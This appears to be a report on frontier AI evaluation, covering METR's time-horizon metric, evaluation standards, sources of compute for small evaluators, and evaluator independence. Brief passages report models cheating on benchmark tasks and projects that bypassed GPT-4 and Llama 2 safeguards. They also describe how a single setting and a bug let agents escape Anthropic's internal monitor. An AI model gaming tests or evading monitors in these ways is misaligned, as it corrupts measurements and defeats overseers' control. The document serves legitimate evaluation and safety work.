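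A time horizon of two hours describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The horizon also does not mean that the agent has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest.

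METR needs about 1,000 runs, six per task, to evaluate one model. It first chooses a scaffold using a separate, smaller set of tasks. The runs should take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks, tasks need repairs and several people review possible cases of cheating. For an open-weight model, METR also has to find a company that runs the model correctly and does not keep the data, since most of METR's tasks are secret.

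### What changed in version 1.1

In January 2026, METR increased the suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the definition or the human time of another 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or an agent could easily cheat. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Timing one person on each of the other 26 would take at least 208 hours, or about $21,000 at $100 an hour, even if everyone succeeded on the first attempt.

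The same models got different results on the new suite. The table shows 50% time horizons in minutes, with 95% margins of error in brackets.

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) |

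Progress looked faster because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although the estimate for the whole period since 2019 stayed at about 196 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them. The additional long tasks still helped by lowering the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

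Updating the metric also left the record incomplete, because METR recalculated results for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured earlier. Some of the others were no longer available, some needed a different scaffold, and some had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend.

### How uncertain is the horizon?

In March 2026, METR (2026) published a review of its statistics and reported a mistake in the fitting procedure. A penalty on steep slopes had made all the curves slightly too shallow. Correcting the mistake reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

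The review also showed that the shape of the curve can make a model look worse when it does better on easy tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but it occasionally failed tasks that take a person only a few minutes. Such failures are very unlikely under a logistic curve, so they make the fit shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR recalculated the fit as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon dropped to nine hours, although its 80% horizon nearly doubled.

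Human times are noisy as well. METR estimates that 80% of individual times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its staff's estimates are within a factor of four. The longest tasks are the most likely to have overestimated lengths, because some of them rank at the top partly by chance. METR estimated the effect of the noise by adding more of it to the times, measuring how the horizon changed and extending that trend back to zero noise. The result suggests that correcting for the noise would lower the horizons of leading models by about 30%, but the reduction could be anywhere from 0% to 60%.

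METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, so outsiders can check the calculation without running a model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable.

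| Choice or source of error | Effect on 50% horizons | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of two either way | METR |
| Another reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models | METR |
| Leaving out public tasks | Usually small, but 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 | METR |
| Noise in human times | Perhaps 30% lower for leading models | METR |
| Counting people's failed attempts | 28% to 47% higher | ErnestScribbler |

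Some of these errors lower the horizon and others raise it, so it would be wrong to add up only the ones that lower it. The trend is more trustworthy than any single estimate. An error that affects all models equally leaves the doubling time unchanged, but one that grows with task length would not. For example, if METR's strongest contractors mostly attempted the hardest tasks, the times for those tasks would be too short. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

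Checking the runs is harder than checking the calculation. About 85% of the tasks are private, which keeps them out of training data but prevents other teams from repeating the evaluation on their own. They would need access to the tasks, the models, the sandboxes and enough compute for about 1,000 runs.

### How well does it cope with the newest models?

Any benchmark becomes less useful when models solve nearly all of it. Understanding AI cites MMLU, a general knowledge test on which the best models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, so differences between them may be noise. Similarly, if an agent solves most of the longest tasks used to estimate its time horizon, there are too few failures to show where its success rate falls to 50%, and the estimate depends increasingly on the curve shape METR assumes.

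METR (2026) described version 1.1 as "nearly saturated" soon after releasing it. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month later, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the result depended almost entirely on how it treated runs in which the model had cheated:

- Counting them as failures, which is METR's normal rule, gave 11.3 hours, with a margin of error of 5 to 40 hours.
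- Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a margin of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

METR considered none of these numbers robust. A written specification can at least ensure that everyone applies the same rule, so that two teams do not report 11 hours and 270 hours for the same model. But METR would have had to repair the tasks and run them again to learn how GPT-5.6 Sol would have done without cheating.

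METR's most recent update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes the new tasks, some of which would take people far longer than those in the original suite, while others are more open-ended. Some abilities kept growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgement than on coding. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

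Open-ended tasks make the test more realistic but slower to score. An automatic check can score 1,000 runs in minutes, whereas a researcher has to read each proposed evaluation. More compute helps an evaluator produce more runs, but it does not provide people to score them.

Some critics think the metric is misleading even when it is calculated correctly. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that it reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers, because the tasks are unrealistic and the sample of people is small and biased. METR acknowledges much of the criticism about realism. Its original tasks are scored automatically, involve no cooperation and rarely penalize mistakes. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures from OpenAI and Google on their internal use of AI. He finds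 that models in real work complete much shorter tasks than the extrapolations suggest, and that the gap is growing.

These criticisms apply most strongly to reading the horizon as a forecast of automation. METR says an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do eight hours of a professional's normal work. The metric is still useful for comparing models on well-defined software tasks. Given the comparison with company data, evaluators should state the type of task whenever they quote a horizon, and perhaps report a second figure for messier work.

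### Standards from small groups

METR built its metric with its own staff and tasks. Other small groups have worked on the formats and tools that let evaluators use one another's results.

Evaluators publish their results in papers, leaderboards, blog posts and log files, often without the details others need to interpret them. *Every Eval Ever* defines a common file format that records who ran an evaluation, which model they tested, the settings and how they calculated the metric. It can also store the outcome of each question or task. The project provides software that converts existing formats, and its public database covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. About 40 researchers gave the project structured feedback, and about 110 other people, including some who run leaderboards and some who work in industry, commented informally.

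A shared format saves compute if it lets evaluators reuse results instead of repeating runs. It could be especially helpful for choosing smaller sets of agent tasks, which requires earlier agents' results on the full benchmark. Few small groups can pay for those runs themselves. Averages are not enough to choose the tasks, so the benefit depends on how many contributors also share results for each task. A shared format also makes it easier to see that two scores came from different settings, but it cannot fix a bad test.

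Inspect Evals standardises the code for published benchmarks. Its volunteers adapt them to run in Inspect, so that two evaluators can start with the same prompts and scoring rules. METR has moved from a private harness to Inspect, and the network recommends Inspect or Moonshot, another evaluation framework, to avoid errors in custom software. If everyone relies on the same program, a mistake in it affects everyone's results, so occasional comparisons with another harness are still useful.

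STREAM (Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) lists what a developer's report should disclose about a test so that readers can judge how much the result proves. Its first version covers tests of chemical and biological abilities. METR staff helped write it, as they did AEF-1. A small group can contribute to a reporting standard with very little compute, but it needs people who have run enough tests to know which missing details make a result impossible to interpret.

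### Official standards

The government network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and later changed its name and shifted its focus to the science of evaluation. Its July 2026 document is the closest thing to an international standard for outside evaluators, although it is voluntary guidance.

The network also asks evaluators to label each version of a test, report the uncertainty of their results and keep full records of runs, including the model version, the company that served the model, the exact version of the code and all the settings. They should also start with small runs and move to the full sweep only once the test works, so that mistakes waste less compute.

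The scope is narrow. The document covers tests with automatic scoring that somebody else has already built. It excludes how to build a test and how to interpret the results. It also leaves out:

- tests of agents, although many of its recommendations apply to them;
- attempts to break a model's safeguards;
- tests of how a model tends to behave, as opposed to what it can do;
- studies of how much a model helps people with a task;
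- assessments that require experts in a field.

These evaluations are among the most expensive and the most important for safety. For agents, the network refers readers to other work, including METR's example protocol and Rabanser and colleagues' study of agent reliability.

The international document builds on NIST AI 800-2, a guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American standards agency that houses CAISI. The network took three principles for designing a test from the guide: results should be comparable, the test should resemble real use, and evaluators should control costs. In July 2026, the network was still citing the guide's initial public draft, which was open to revision when the network used it.

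The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The test should measure what it is supposed to, the result should hold outside the test, and someone else should be able to get the same result. To show that a long agent evaluation is reproducible, an evaluator may have to pay for a second full run.

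### Is it too early for standards?

A standard written today might lock in methods that researchers will soon abandon. A regulator that adopted version 1.0 of METR's time horizon in March 2025 would have prescribed 170 tasks, some with faulty scoring, and a harness that METR stopped using within a year. A rule for models with a horizon above 20 hours would now depend on measurements from version 1.1 that METR does not trust.

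Standards can also influence what people measure. The network warns that automated scoring creates pressure to test abilities that are easy to score by machine. If evaluators get recognition for following a standard that covers only automated tests, they may neglect the open-ended tasks on which models currently do worst.

Evaluators can standardise some parts of their work much earlier than others. It is good practice to keep the final tasks separate from the tuning tasks, save run records and report a margin of error, whatever the test measures. Because METR kept and published its data, it could find its own fitting mistake and outsiders could check its results. Without these common practices, nobody can separate a difference between models from a difference between harnesses, which makes it harder to tell which methods are immature.

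The objection is much stronger against fixed tasks, scores and thresholds. These need version numbers and a review date. When a new version comes out, evaluators should run several older models on both versions, as METR did, so that readers can tell how much of a change in results comes from the test. This takes compute every time, and a small group can easily skip it because it produces no findings about new models.

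A standard can also demand too much too early. If good practice requires eight runs per task, a second harness and a full reproduction, only wealthy organisations will meet it, and a careful test by a university group may count for less than a developer's own. The network lists as open questions whether versions of an evaluation that use less compute count as good practice, and which steps an evaluator with few resources should put first.

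## Where can small evaluators get compute today?

Small evaluators can get compute from AI developers, cloud companies, foundations, a cluster for safety researchers and public programmes. Awards range from $1,000 in credits to several million dollars, and the larger ones usually take longer to arrive. Almost all of these schemes fund research projects with a planned start and end, but a new model can come out at any time.

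### Credits from developers

Anthropic and OpenAI both give outside researchers free use of their models. Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program offers $1,000 in API credits, or more in rare cases, for work on safety and alignment topics that the company considers high priority (*What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, 2026). Staff review applications on the first Monday of each month. They receive thousands a month and do not reply to rejected applicants.

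OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* offers up to $1,000 in credits for research on topics such as misuse, fairness and the effects of AI on society. OpenAI reviews applications in March, June, September and December. The credits arrive four to six weeks later and expire after a year. Applicants must belong to a university or another research organisation, or to a nonprofit that does research, according to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. OpenAI does not extend grants, but groups that need more can reapply.

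With caching, the software-repair sweep of 2,000 runs would cost about $3,000 on GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI's largest grant would pay for a third of it. Anthropic's $1,000 would cover 37 tasks on Claude Fable 5.2, at the $26.54 per task that Artificial Analysis measured. Credits of this size suit pilots, automated judges and small studies with cheaper models. The credits also come from the companies whose models the evaluator is testing, which raises a question about the evaluator's independence.

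Both schemes cover only models that anyone can already use. Anthropic reserves unreleased models for a very small number of testing partners and offers no fine-tuning through its programme. Some researchers can use a separate form to get access to retired models at normal prices, which could help an evaluator who wants to run older models on a revised test. Rate limits can also be an obstacle, because the owner of a free-tier OpenAI account must register a payment card to get a higher limit, even if credits will cover all the use.

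Developers have also occasionally paid for tests to be written. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025), which compares what developers offer outside researchers, lists a one-off Anthropic programme from 2024 that funded third parties to develop evaluations.

Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells a fine-tuning service called Tinker, gives much larger credits. It offers up to $50,000 for safety research on open-weight models, according to its *Announcing Safety Research Grants*. One suggested topic is the worst a model could do after release, including after harmful fine-tuning. Grants for other research start at $5,000, according to the company's *Tinker*. Because the company runs the chips, a small group doesn't need anyone who can manage a cluster. But a hosted service can fine-tune only the models its operator supports, which may not include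 a newly released one.

### Cloud credits and foundation grants

Evaluators can use cloud credits to rent chips and host an open-weight model until the credits run out. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, $10,000 in credits buys 4,000 GPU-hours. That is enough to run Kimi K3 on 32 chips, the setup Hyperstack used, for a little over five days.

Some cloud credits are only for certain research topics. According to AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions*, Microsoft offered American research teams up to $3.5 million in credits in 2025 for drug discovery, new materials and chip design. Teams had about six weeks to apply, and the projects ran from October to the following June. A project to test new language models would have been hard to fit into any of the three topics.

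Credits do not guarantee access to chips. Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari*, which relays a Politico story, reports that smaller labs and companies are struggling to get capacity for advanced research. The big providers often prefer long contracts with the largest AI laboratories, which makes it hard to rent dozens of linked chips for ten days at short notice.

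Foundation grants are larger and more flexible. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that funds research on controlling risks from advanced AI, lets applicants request money for compute or time on its own computing resources. It also offers API credits with leading developers and help from software engineers. According to Granted AI, a website that lists grants, the 2026 round accepted applications from 18 February to 17 May, with answers due in the summer. It lists grants of up to $1 million in the lower tier and up to $5 million or more in the higher tier, over one to three years. Even a lower-tier grant could cover the roughly $320,000 that running everything eight times would have cost HAL.

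Other funders move faster. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered about $10 million in autumn 2026, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Astralis expected to reply within four weeks and decide within eight. The call was about how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe, and independent evaluation was only one of the roles it mentioned.

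### The Center for AI Safety's cluster

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, runs a free cluster for research on machine learning safety. CAIS's *Compute Cluster* lists 80 A100 chips, the generation before the H100, down from the 256 that CAIS listed in 2025. In 2025, CAIS accepted new outside applications only from researchers with Schmidt Sciences grants, and its general form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, was marked closed. The current page links to an application form, but a group should ask whether CAIS is taking new projects before planning to use the cluster.

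The Center for AI Safety (CAIS)'s *New Project Approval Form* sets out the rules for users. CAIS must approve each project in advance, and the lead researcher can add four collaborators without further permission. Access normally lasts for one or two periods of about four months, ending at a review in February, June or October. Full project users have no cap on GPU-hours. Jobs stop after 48 hours unless staff allow longer, and the scheduler gives lower priority to jobs that need many chips. Queues are longest before the deadlines of the big academic conferences.

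These rules suit fine-tuning models, studying their internal activity and training models with planted flaws. The 40 models in the earlier example would take 800 GPU-hours, or ten hours on the whole cluster. CAIS also accepts work that developers' credit schemes may not allow. One project it supported bypassed the safeguards of GPT-4 and other models. Another spent a few hundred dollars to get Meta's Llama 2 to refuse fewer than 1% of harmful requests.

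Agent tests are harder to run on the Center for AI Safety's cluster. *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation* lists Docker support as planned for the coming months. Evaluators commonly use Docker, a program, to create sandboxes. Each user gets 500 GB of storage by default, less than a third of the 1.56 TB Kimi K3 needs, but staff can put a model into shared storage, usually within 24 hours of a request. The documentation still describes the 256-chip cluster, so some of these details may have changed.

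### The National AI Research Resource

The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) connects American researchers with computing, data, models and training from many organisations. Congress ordered a plan for it in 2020, and the NAIRR Task Force, a group of government, university and private-sector experts, delivered one in January 2023. The plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), estimated that NAIRR would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Of that, $2.25 billion would pay for the resources themselves, with $750 million of new investment every two years to keep the equipment up to date.

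The task force proposed a separate budget of $55 million to $65 million a year for an operating body that would run the access portal, manage allocations and support users. Supercomputing centres and other providers would run most of the hardware. The intended users included nonprofits, startups and small businesses as well as universities. The task force also named AI auditing, testing and evaluation among the areas that wider access could help.

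The National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that leads NAIRR, started a pilot in January 2024. It relied on contributions from 13 other federal agencies and 28 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies. NSF lists what each partner promised, and some of the pledges would suit evaluators well:

- OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and the effects of AI on society.
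- Microsoft offered $20 million in cloud credits, along with access to leading models.
- Nvidia offered $24 million worth of time on its cloud platform.
- Hugging Face offered 100 compute grants for uses that include model evaluation and fine-tuning.
- Another partner offered a million GPU-hours.

Other pledges to NAIRR would not help small evaluators. Anthropic, for example, pledged API access for ten researchers working on climate change. Partners can also run out of what they pledged, and NAIRR then removes the resource from its catalogue.

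The NAIRR Pilot's first call for projects, in early 2024, invited work on testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI systems (San Diego Supercomputer Center, 2024). Under the *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions*, projects were expected to finish within six months. Reviewers considered whether the team was ready to start, whether the method was feasible and how much experience the team had with advanced computing. The last criterion favours groups that have already used a cluster.

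Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* describes the rules of a broader call that opened in May 2024. One of the call's focus areas covers safety, reliability, security and privacy, and others include cancer treatment and agriculture. Researchers at American universities, nonprofits, public agencies and research centres may apply, as may startups and small businesses that have federal grants. Each resource can have narrower rules. Projects last 12 months, and teams that apply by the 15th of a month should hear by the end of that month.

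At one point in 2024, NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* warned that decisions could take as long as three months because of the number of requests. The pilot set no upper limit on how much compute a team could request. By September 2026 it had supported more than 800 research projects, according to NSF.

### Money for coordination and money for chips

On 1 September 2026, NSF announced an operations centre for NAIRR. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will run it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center under a five-year, $35 million award, according to *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). The centre will build a single national portal, coordinate the organisations that supply resources, train users and move parts of the pilot into a long-term service.

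The award provides $7 million a year for organisation and staff, roughly an eighth of what the task force thought the operating body would need. If the centre spent all of it on renting chips at $2.50 an hour instead, it could keep only about 320 running year-round.

Money for equipment comes from elsewhere. In August 2026, NSF announced $100 million for State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, which will expand access to compute and data and train people to use them. Another NSF programme awarded $83 million for data infrastructure. Together, they amount to less than a quarter of the $750 million that the task force wanted for each two-year round. Donations from companies, which decide what to give, remain important.

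A single portal and support desk could save a small group's staff from learning a different application process and software setup for every supplier, but they cannot shorten the queue for chips.

NAIRR's legal position is not settled. Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* reports that the pilot was due to expire in January 2026 and is now becoming a permanent part of NSF's infrastructure. MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* reports that senators from both parties reintroduced a bill in 2026 to establish NAIRR formally. The operations centre's leaders have also aligned it with the Genesis Mission, a federal drive to speed up scientific discovery with AI. Evaluators may therefore have to compete for compute with projects that use AI to do science.

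### Britain's donated compute

A British scheme could suit evaluators better. In October 2026, Nvidia pledged compute worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Most of it will go to the wider British research community, and the rest to Imperial College London and to laboratories led by Oxford and University College London. The planned work includes secure sandboxes, reproducible research and safety benchmarks.

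At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the $50 million a year would keep about 2,300 chips running continuously. The number could be lower if Nvidia values its donation at a higher hourly price. Nvidia will pay for access through cloud companies based in Britain, but it has yet to agree on the companies, technical setup or commercial terms. A British group cannot plan its 2027 tests around the pledge until those are settled.

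### How the sources compare

| Source | Who may apply | Amount and duration | Time to a decision | Uses it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic credits | Safety and alignment researchers in supported countries | $1,000, rarely more | Monthly review | Pilots, judges |
| OpenAI credits | Members of research organisations, nonprofits that do research | Up to $1,000 for 12 months | Quarterly review, then 4 to 6 weeks | Pilots, judges |
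| Thinking Machines credits | Safety researchers who study open-weight models | Up to $50,000 | – | Fine-tuning, planted flaws |
| Schmidt Sciences grants | Researchers who answer its call | Up to $5 million or more, 1 to 3 years | Call closes in May, answers in summer | Nearly all, since the grant can pay for compute |
| Center for AI Safety cluster | Safety projects that CAIS approves | No cap on GPU-hours, 4 or 8 months | – | Internal activity, fine-tuning, planted flaws |
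| NAIRR pilot | American universities, nonprofits, agencies, some small firms | No set limit in 2024, 12 months | 2 to 6 weeks, longer when busy | Hosting, fine-tuning, tasks that train models |
| Nvidia pledge | British safety and security researchers | $50 million a year in total, 5 years | Terms not yet agreed | Agent tests, sandboxes |

### Rules that suit other kinds of research

Eligibility rules exclude some capable evaluators. NAIRR does not consider applications from personal email addresses, so a volunteer without an employer cannot apply alone. Groups outside the United States cannot apply at all. Some company schemes are narrower. For example, OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* accepts only faculty and postdoctoral researchers who have published in the past three years. The EvalEval Coalition's study has three authors who list no institution, and rules like these would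 exclude them.

Batch queues also make it hard to test agents. On most research clusters, a job starts only when the scheduler reaches it, but an agent test needs a live endpoint (an address where the model answers each request within seconds or minutes) for as long as any agent is working. For short tasks, an evaluator can submit one job that loads the model and runs the harness beside it. On longer tasks, a 48-hour limit can cut agents off mid-task, and the evaluator loses those runs unless the harness can save and resume them. Rented cloud machines avoid the problem, so a NAIRR applicant who tests agents should ask for cloud time instead of supercomputer time.

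Limits on hazardous testing matter most to safety evaluators, who have to ask a model for help with a cyberattack to find out whether it will comply. Anthropic does not exempt credit holders from its usage policy, and its staff act when an account's rate of violations passes a threshold. Researchers who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can seek an exemption through that person, and others can apply to a bounty programme for bypassing the model's safeguards. OpenAI also holds researchers to its normal policies and tells those who lose access by mistake to appeal.

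Hosting an open-weight model avoids these policies, but the owner of the chips may still restrict what runs on them. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy lead NAIRR's secure branch, which is meant to protect sensitive data, such as health records, from unauthorized access. A test of a dangerous agent instead needs controls that keep the agent from reaching anything outside its sandbox.

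### Two weeks to test a new model

Suppose a five-person American nonprofit wants to test every large open-weight model within two weeks of its release. It wants to run agents on its 200 software tasks and fine-tune each model to see whether dangerous abilities come back. If a model the size of Kimi K3 comes out on 16 November 2026, the group has until 30 November.

The agent runs are easy to arrange if a cloud company offers the model through an API, and the group can start them as soon as its harness works. At the $0.19 per task that Arena's users typically paid for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 2,000 runs would cost $380. A model ten times as expensive would cost $3,800. The group doesn't need a grant programme for this if it accepts that its secret tasks will pass through another company's servers.

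Fine-tuning means holding the model, which takes about 32 chips even with the methods that save memory. Ten days on 32 chips is 7,680 GPU-hours, which costs about $19,200. If the group looks for that compute only when the model appears, every answer comes too late:

| Where the group applies on 16 November | Earliest answer | Days after release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 December | 21 |
| NAIRR, whose November deadline passed the day before | By 31 December | Up to 45 |
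| OpenAI | Credits from late December at the earliest | 43 or more |
| Schmidt Sciences, if its 2026 calendar repeats | Summer 2027 | About 200 or more |

Evaluators could not use the Anthropic and OpenAI credits to run another company's model, although the credits could pay for a judge model. Thinking Machines' grant would be large enough, but it would help only if Tinker supports the new model in time.

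The group does better if it already has access. CAIS allows a lead researcher and four collaborators without extra permission, and an approved project could have the model in shared storage within a day or so. But the group would need 32 of the cluster's 80 chips, and the scheduler would put such a large job behind smaller ones. The ten days would also take five 48-hour jobs. If other users kept the cluster busy, the group could spend much of its two weeks in the queue.

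A 12-month NAIRR allocation of cloud time looks more promising. If twelve large models come out in a year, the group needs about 92,000 GPU-hours, worth $230,000. It can apply months ahead and describe the tests without naming the models. Reviewers may hesitate to commit that much compute to testing models that do not exist yet, and the group has to apply again every year. A foundation grant could cover the same amount for up to three years and let the group choose its supplier.

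Neither guarantees 32 linked chips on the day a model appears, because cloud companies may have none free. The group could reserve the chips all year for about $700,000, but it would use them for only 120 days. They would be idle for the rest of the year, when other small groups could use them for work that has no deadline, such as training models with planted flaws.

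## Can evaluators stay independent if developers supply the compute?

The nonprofit in the last example could reserve 32 chips for a year and test every large open-weight model as it came out. Those chips would not help it test GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the parameters and decide who may use the models, how fast they answer and for how long. Evaluators can still reach their own conclusions under these terms, and METR has published several that the developers hosting it probably disliked. Developers have more influence over which questions evaluators can investigate and how much compute they can use than over what they conclude.

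### What the developer controls

Once a closed model is released, an evaluator can pay to test it like any other customer. Before release, the developer invites testers, sets the terms and usually supplies free compute. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers all its outside assessors payment, free model use or both, and some decline the payment. OpenAI says payment never depends on the results.

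In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they now got days with a new model instead of weeks. Testers also said that researchers often shared a single endpoint with others and reached its usage cap before they could run a large evaluation.

A cap like this can change the result. Suppose a developer gives outside testers one endpoint that processes two million tokens a minute (an invented figure), and one team wants to run AISI's 71 hacking tasks five times each, with up to 50 million tokens per run. If every run uses its full budget, the team needs 17.75 billion tokens, or a little over six days of continuous use. If four teams doing the same work share the endpoint equally, each needs almost 25 days.

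With only five days before release, the team's share is 3.6 billion tokens. The team can cut the budget to about 10 million tokens per run, or keep it at 50 million and attempt each task once. Agents need more than 10 million tokens to solve some of AISI's tasks, so the smaller budget would probably make the model look less capable than it is. A single attempt per task would widen the margin of error, and the team couldn't measure how consistently the model solves each task.

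Evaluators also depend on developers for information about how to run a model well. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the harness used compaction, which summarises the older part of the transcript. An outside team that doesn't know this may choose a worse setting and report a lower score.

Some of the trouble comes from disorganisation. In a forum discussion titled *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, one commenter recalls that during early work between Anthropic and METR, it was difficult to keep the model running for outsiders while Anthropic was rebuilding its systems. Both organisations were also growing so fast that their contact people kept changing. An evaluator with five days of access loses a fifth of that time if the endpoint is down for a day, whatever the reason.

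The company that runs the model can also record what evaluators ask it. This is a problem for secret tests, since the questions could end up in training data. OpenAI says it has given evaluators access without data retention where they needed it.

A lack of compute can also limit outside evaluators to reviewing the developer's own work. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, it fine-tuned a version to find out how dangerous malicious users could make it. It asked outside assessors to comment on its methods and results instead of repeating the experiment, because few organisations outside the major laboratories have the necessary infrastructure and expertise. OpenAI made changes in response to some comments and published its reasons for rejecting the others, but nobody outside the company had produced the results. A shared cluster could help, because outsiders can fine-tune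 an open-weight model themselves once it is released.

### Permission to publish

OpenAI's 2025 post includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Evaluators keep the right to use their work for non-commercial research, but they need OpenAI's written approval before publishing. The contracts treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, along with anything an evaluator discovers by using them. The terms of the agreement are also confidential, so an evaluator would need OpenAI's permission to disclose them.

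OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it cites reports that METR, Apollo Research and Irregular published after such reviews. A check for trade secrets is easy to defend, and a developer can often correct mistakes. The accuracy check is riskier when the developer also has a right of approval, because the developer and the evaluator may disagree about what a result means.

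An evaluator will also want access to the developer's next model. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers "have to stay on their good side" because companies give access voluntarily. Chan attributes short testing windows and limited API access to this voluntary arrangement. Axios names no tester who lost access over a critical report, so the risk of losing access that way is plausible but undocumented. It could still affect which studies an evaluator proposes.

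### What AEF-1 asks for

In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent testers, published AEF-1, an attempt to set minimum terms for evaluations. It covers access to the model, adequate compute and time, analytic autonomy (the freedom to choose methods and reach conclusions) and transparency about the terms. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adds that it also addresses payment that depends on the result and recusal of evaluators who have a conflict of interest.

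It makes sense to consider compute and time together, because more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. The sweep that needed almost 25 days on a shared endpoint would just fit into the 20 business days (four weeks) that AEF-1 describes as often necessary, but it would take only about six days if the team had the endpoint to itself. A standard that fixed only the number of days would let a developer offer four weeks on an endpoint too slow to use.

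AEF-1 is voluntary, so developers can offer less than it asks for. An evaluator can then decline the work, or do what it can and disclose the shortfall, as SecureBio did when it got four days instead of five. Readers can then trust the result less, but the missing runs still aren't done. Disclosure also requires a contract that lets the evaluator describe its terms. Developers are probably most likely to meet the standard when many evaluators ask for the same conditions, since they can easily replace one small group that refuses.

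### From API access to desks inside the company

In 2026, some evaluators started working inside AI companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines an embedded assessment as one in which independent evaluators get access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, much as an employee would. It argues that many risks now arise from how developers use their own models, and that evaluators can see little of this through an API. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and food production.

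METR did the first embedded assessment in March 2026, when one staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. Changing a single setting made an agent's activity appear to come from another program, so the monitor didn't apply to it. Because of a bug, the monitor also didn't cover helper agents at all when another agent started them. API access alone would not have revealed either fault.

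The second assessment followed the Hugging Face incident. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, went to OpenAI for a visit that was planned for two days but lasted six. They had about 1,300 records of agent runs and 1.2 million message board entries to examine. Charnock and colleagues report that the AI-assisted analysis cost roughly $400,000 in API credits, ten times HAL's total spending. The evaluators could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

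In September 2026, the chief executives of both companies promised more. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised outsiders employee-like access at OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can see that information and publish their evidence and conclusions.

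### Anthropic's three tiers

Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access that Anthropic is developing:

- At the first level, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish.
- At the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, and the evaluators can publicly challenge them.
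- At the third, they have employee-like access and similar publication rights.

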